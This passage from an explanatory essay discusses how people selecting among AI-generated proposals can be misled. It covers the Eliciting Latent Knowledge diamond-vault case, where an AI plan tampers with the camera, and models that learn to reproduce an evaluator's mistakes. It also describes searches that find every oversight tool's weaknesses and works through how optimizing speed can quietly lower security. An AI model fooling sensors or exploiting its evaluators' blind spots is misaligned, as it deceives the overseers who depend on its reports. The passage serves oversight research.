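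The guarantee concerns average rewards during training, so a selector can't use it to conclude that the verdict on a particular proposal is right. The researchers also haven't shown that current language models can learn to debate this way. The theorem needed checking too, and three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

### Information that a tool's report leaves out

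A model may also contain the information a selector needs and still give a misleading answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible series of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

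One plan stops a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The two videos look the same, but to predict the second one correctly, the model must have represented the tampering in some way. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

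People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the model has represented into an answer would do as well as one that predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong, which is when the selector most needs the reporter that translates.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors alone, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. This is a stronger version of the objection that tools only move the problem, since a search for proposals that satisfy every tool also tends to find each new tool's weaknesses.

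Friedl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to code. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether programs are correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's labels. Both would give the same answers until a program contained a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The researchers prove that perfect feedback during training can't rule out the second result if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't favor any one of several models that perform equally well. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, a model that performs optimally under that feedback will reproduce them. The first theorem shows that the bad result is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a model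 reaches its answers.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested one such method. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate an answer from a model's internal activity. The probes could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers. A selector who uses a probe on harder questions still has to determine whether it works on them.

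### Attributes that nobody thought to check

Even if every tool were accurate, a selector could still be misled by seeing only some of the attributes that matter. Suppose an AI offers ten versions of the file function, and a new tool measures their speed. Following links takes time, so the fastest versions may skip this step and let a link lead outside "/safedir". A selector who hasn't thought about links would see only that these versions are faster, and might choose one of them.

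In the earlier model, the highest-scoring of ten proposals on an attribute averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If speed has a correlation of −.3 with security, choosing the fastest proposal lowers security by an average of 1.54 × .3, or .46 standard deviations. A correlation of +.3 would raise security by the same amount, so choosing by a revealed attribute can also improve an unrevealed one.

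Whether the overall choice gets worse depends on how much the unrevealed attribute matters. Suppose the selector can already see how clearly each version is written, and clarity is unrelated to speed or security. The selector values clarity and speed equally. Revealing speed raises the average gain on those two attributes from 1.54 to 2.18, an improvement of .64. But choosing partly on speed lowers security by

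1.54 × .3 / √2 ≈ .33

If security matters *w* times as much as either of the other attributes, the average change in the value of the choice is .64 − .33*w*.

| Importance of security relative to speed | Average effect of revealing speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | +.64 |
| 1 | +.31 |
| 2 | −.02 |
| 3 | −.34 |
| 5 | −.99 |

Revealing speed therefore makes the choice worse if security matters more than about twice as much as speed. More proposals would increase both the gain in speed and the loss in security, but the threshold would stay the same. A stronger negative correlation between speed and security would lower the threshold. The correlation could strengthen if developers kept training the AI to produce faster programs without checking their security.

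The harm comes from not knowing about the trade-off. A selector who knows about it can give speed less weight, or even treat high speed as a warning. Suppose speed is the only attribute the selector can see, and security matters five times as much. Choosing the slowest version would lose 1.54 on speed but gain .46 on security, which is worth 2.31, for an average net gain of .77. A selector can always ignore a new measurement, so using it correctly can't make their expected result worse, apart from the resources needed to obtain it.

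A selector who doesn't know what is missing can still limit the damage by not optimizing a measured attribute more than necessary. If any version above average speed is fast enough, choosing one of them at random lowers security by only 0.24 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.46 for choosing the fastest of ten. The selector can then look for other differences among the versions that are fast enough.

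Open-ended reviews can help find those differences. Tests and proofs check requirements that someone has already stated, but a critique model can mention links that the selector never asked about. It may still miss an attribute that was also absent from its training. People who will use or maintain the program, or live with the results of a plan, may notice other attributes. The selector can ask some of them to compare the highest-scoring proposal with a lower-scoring one before they see the scores.
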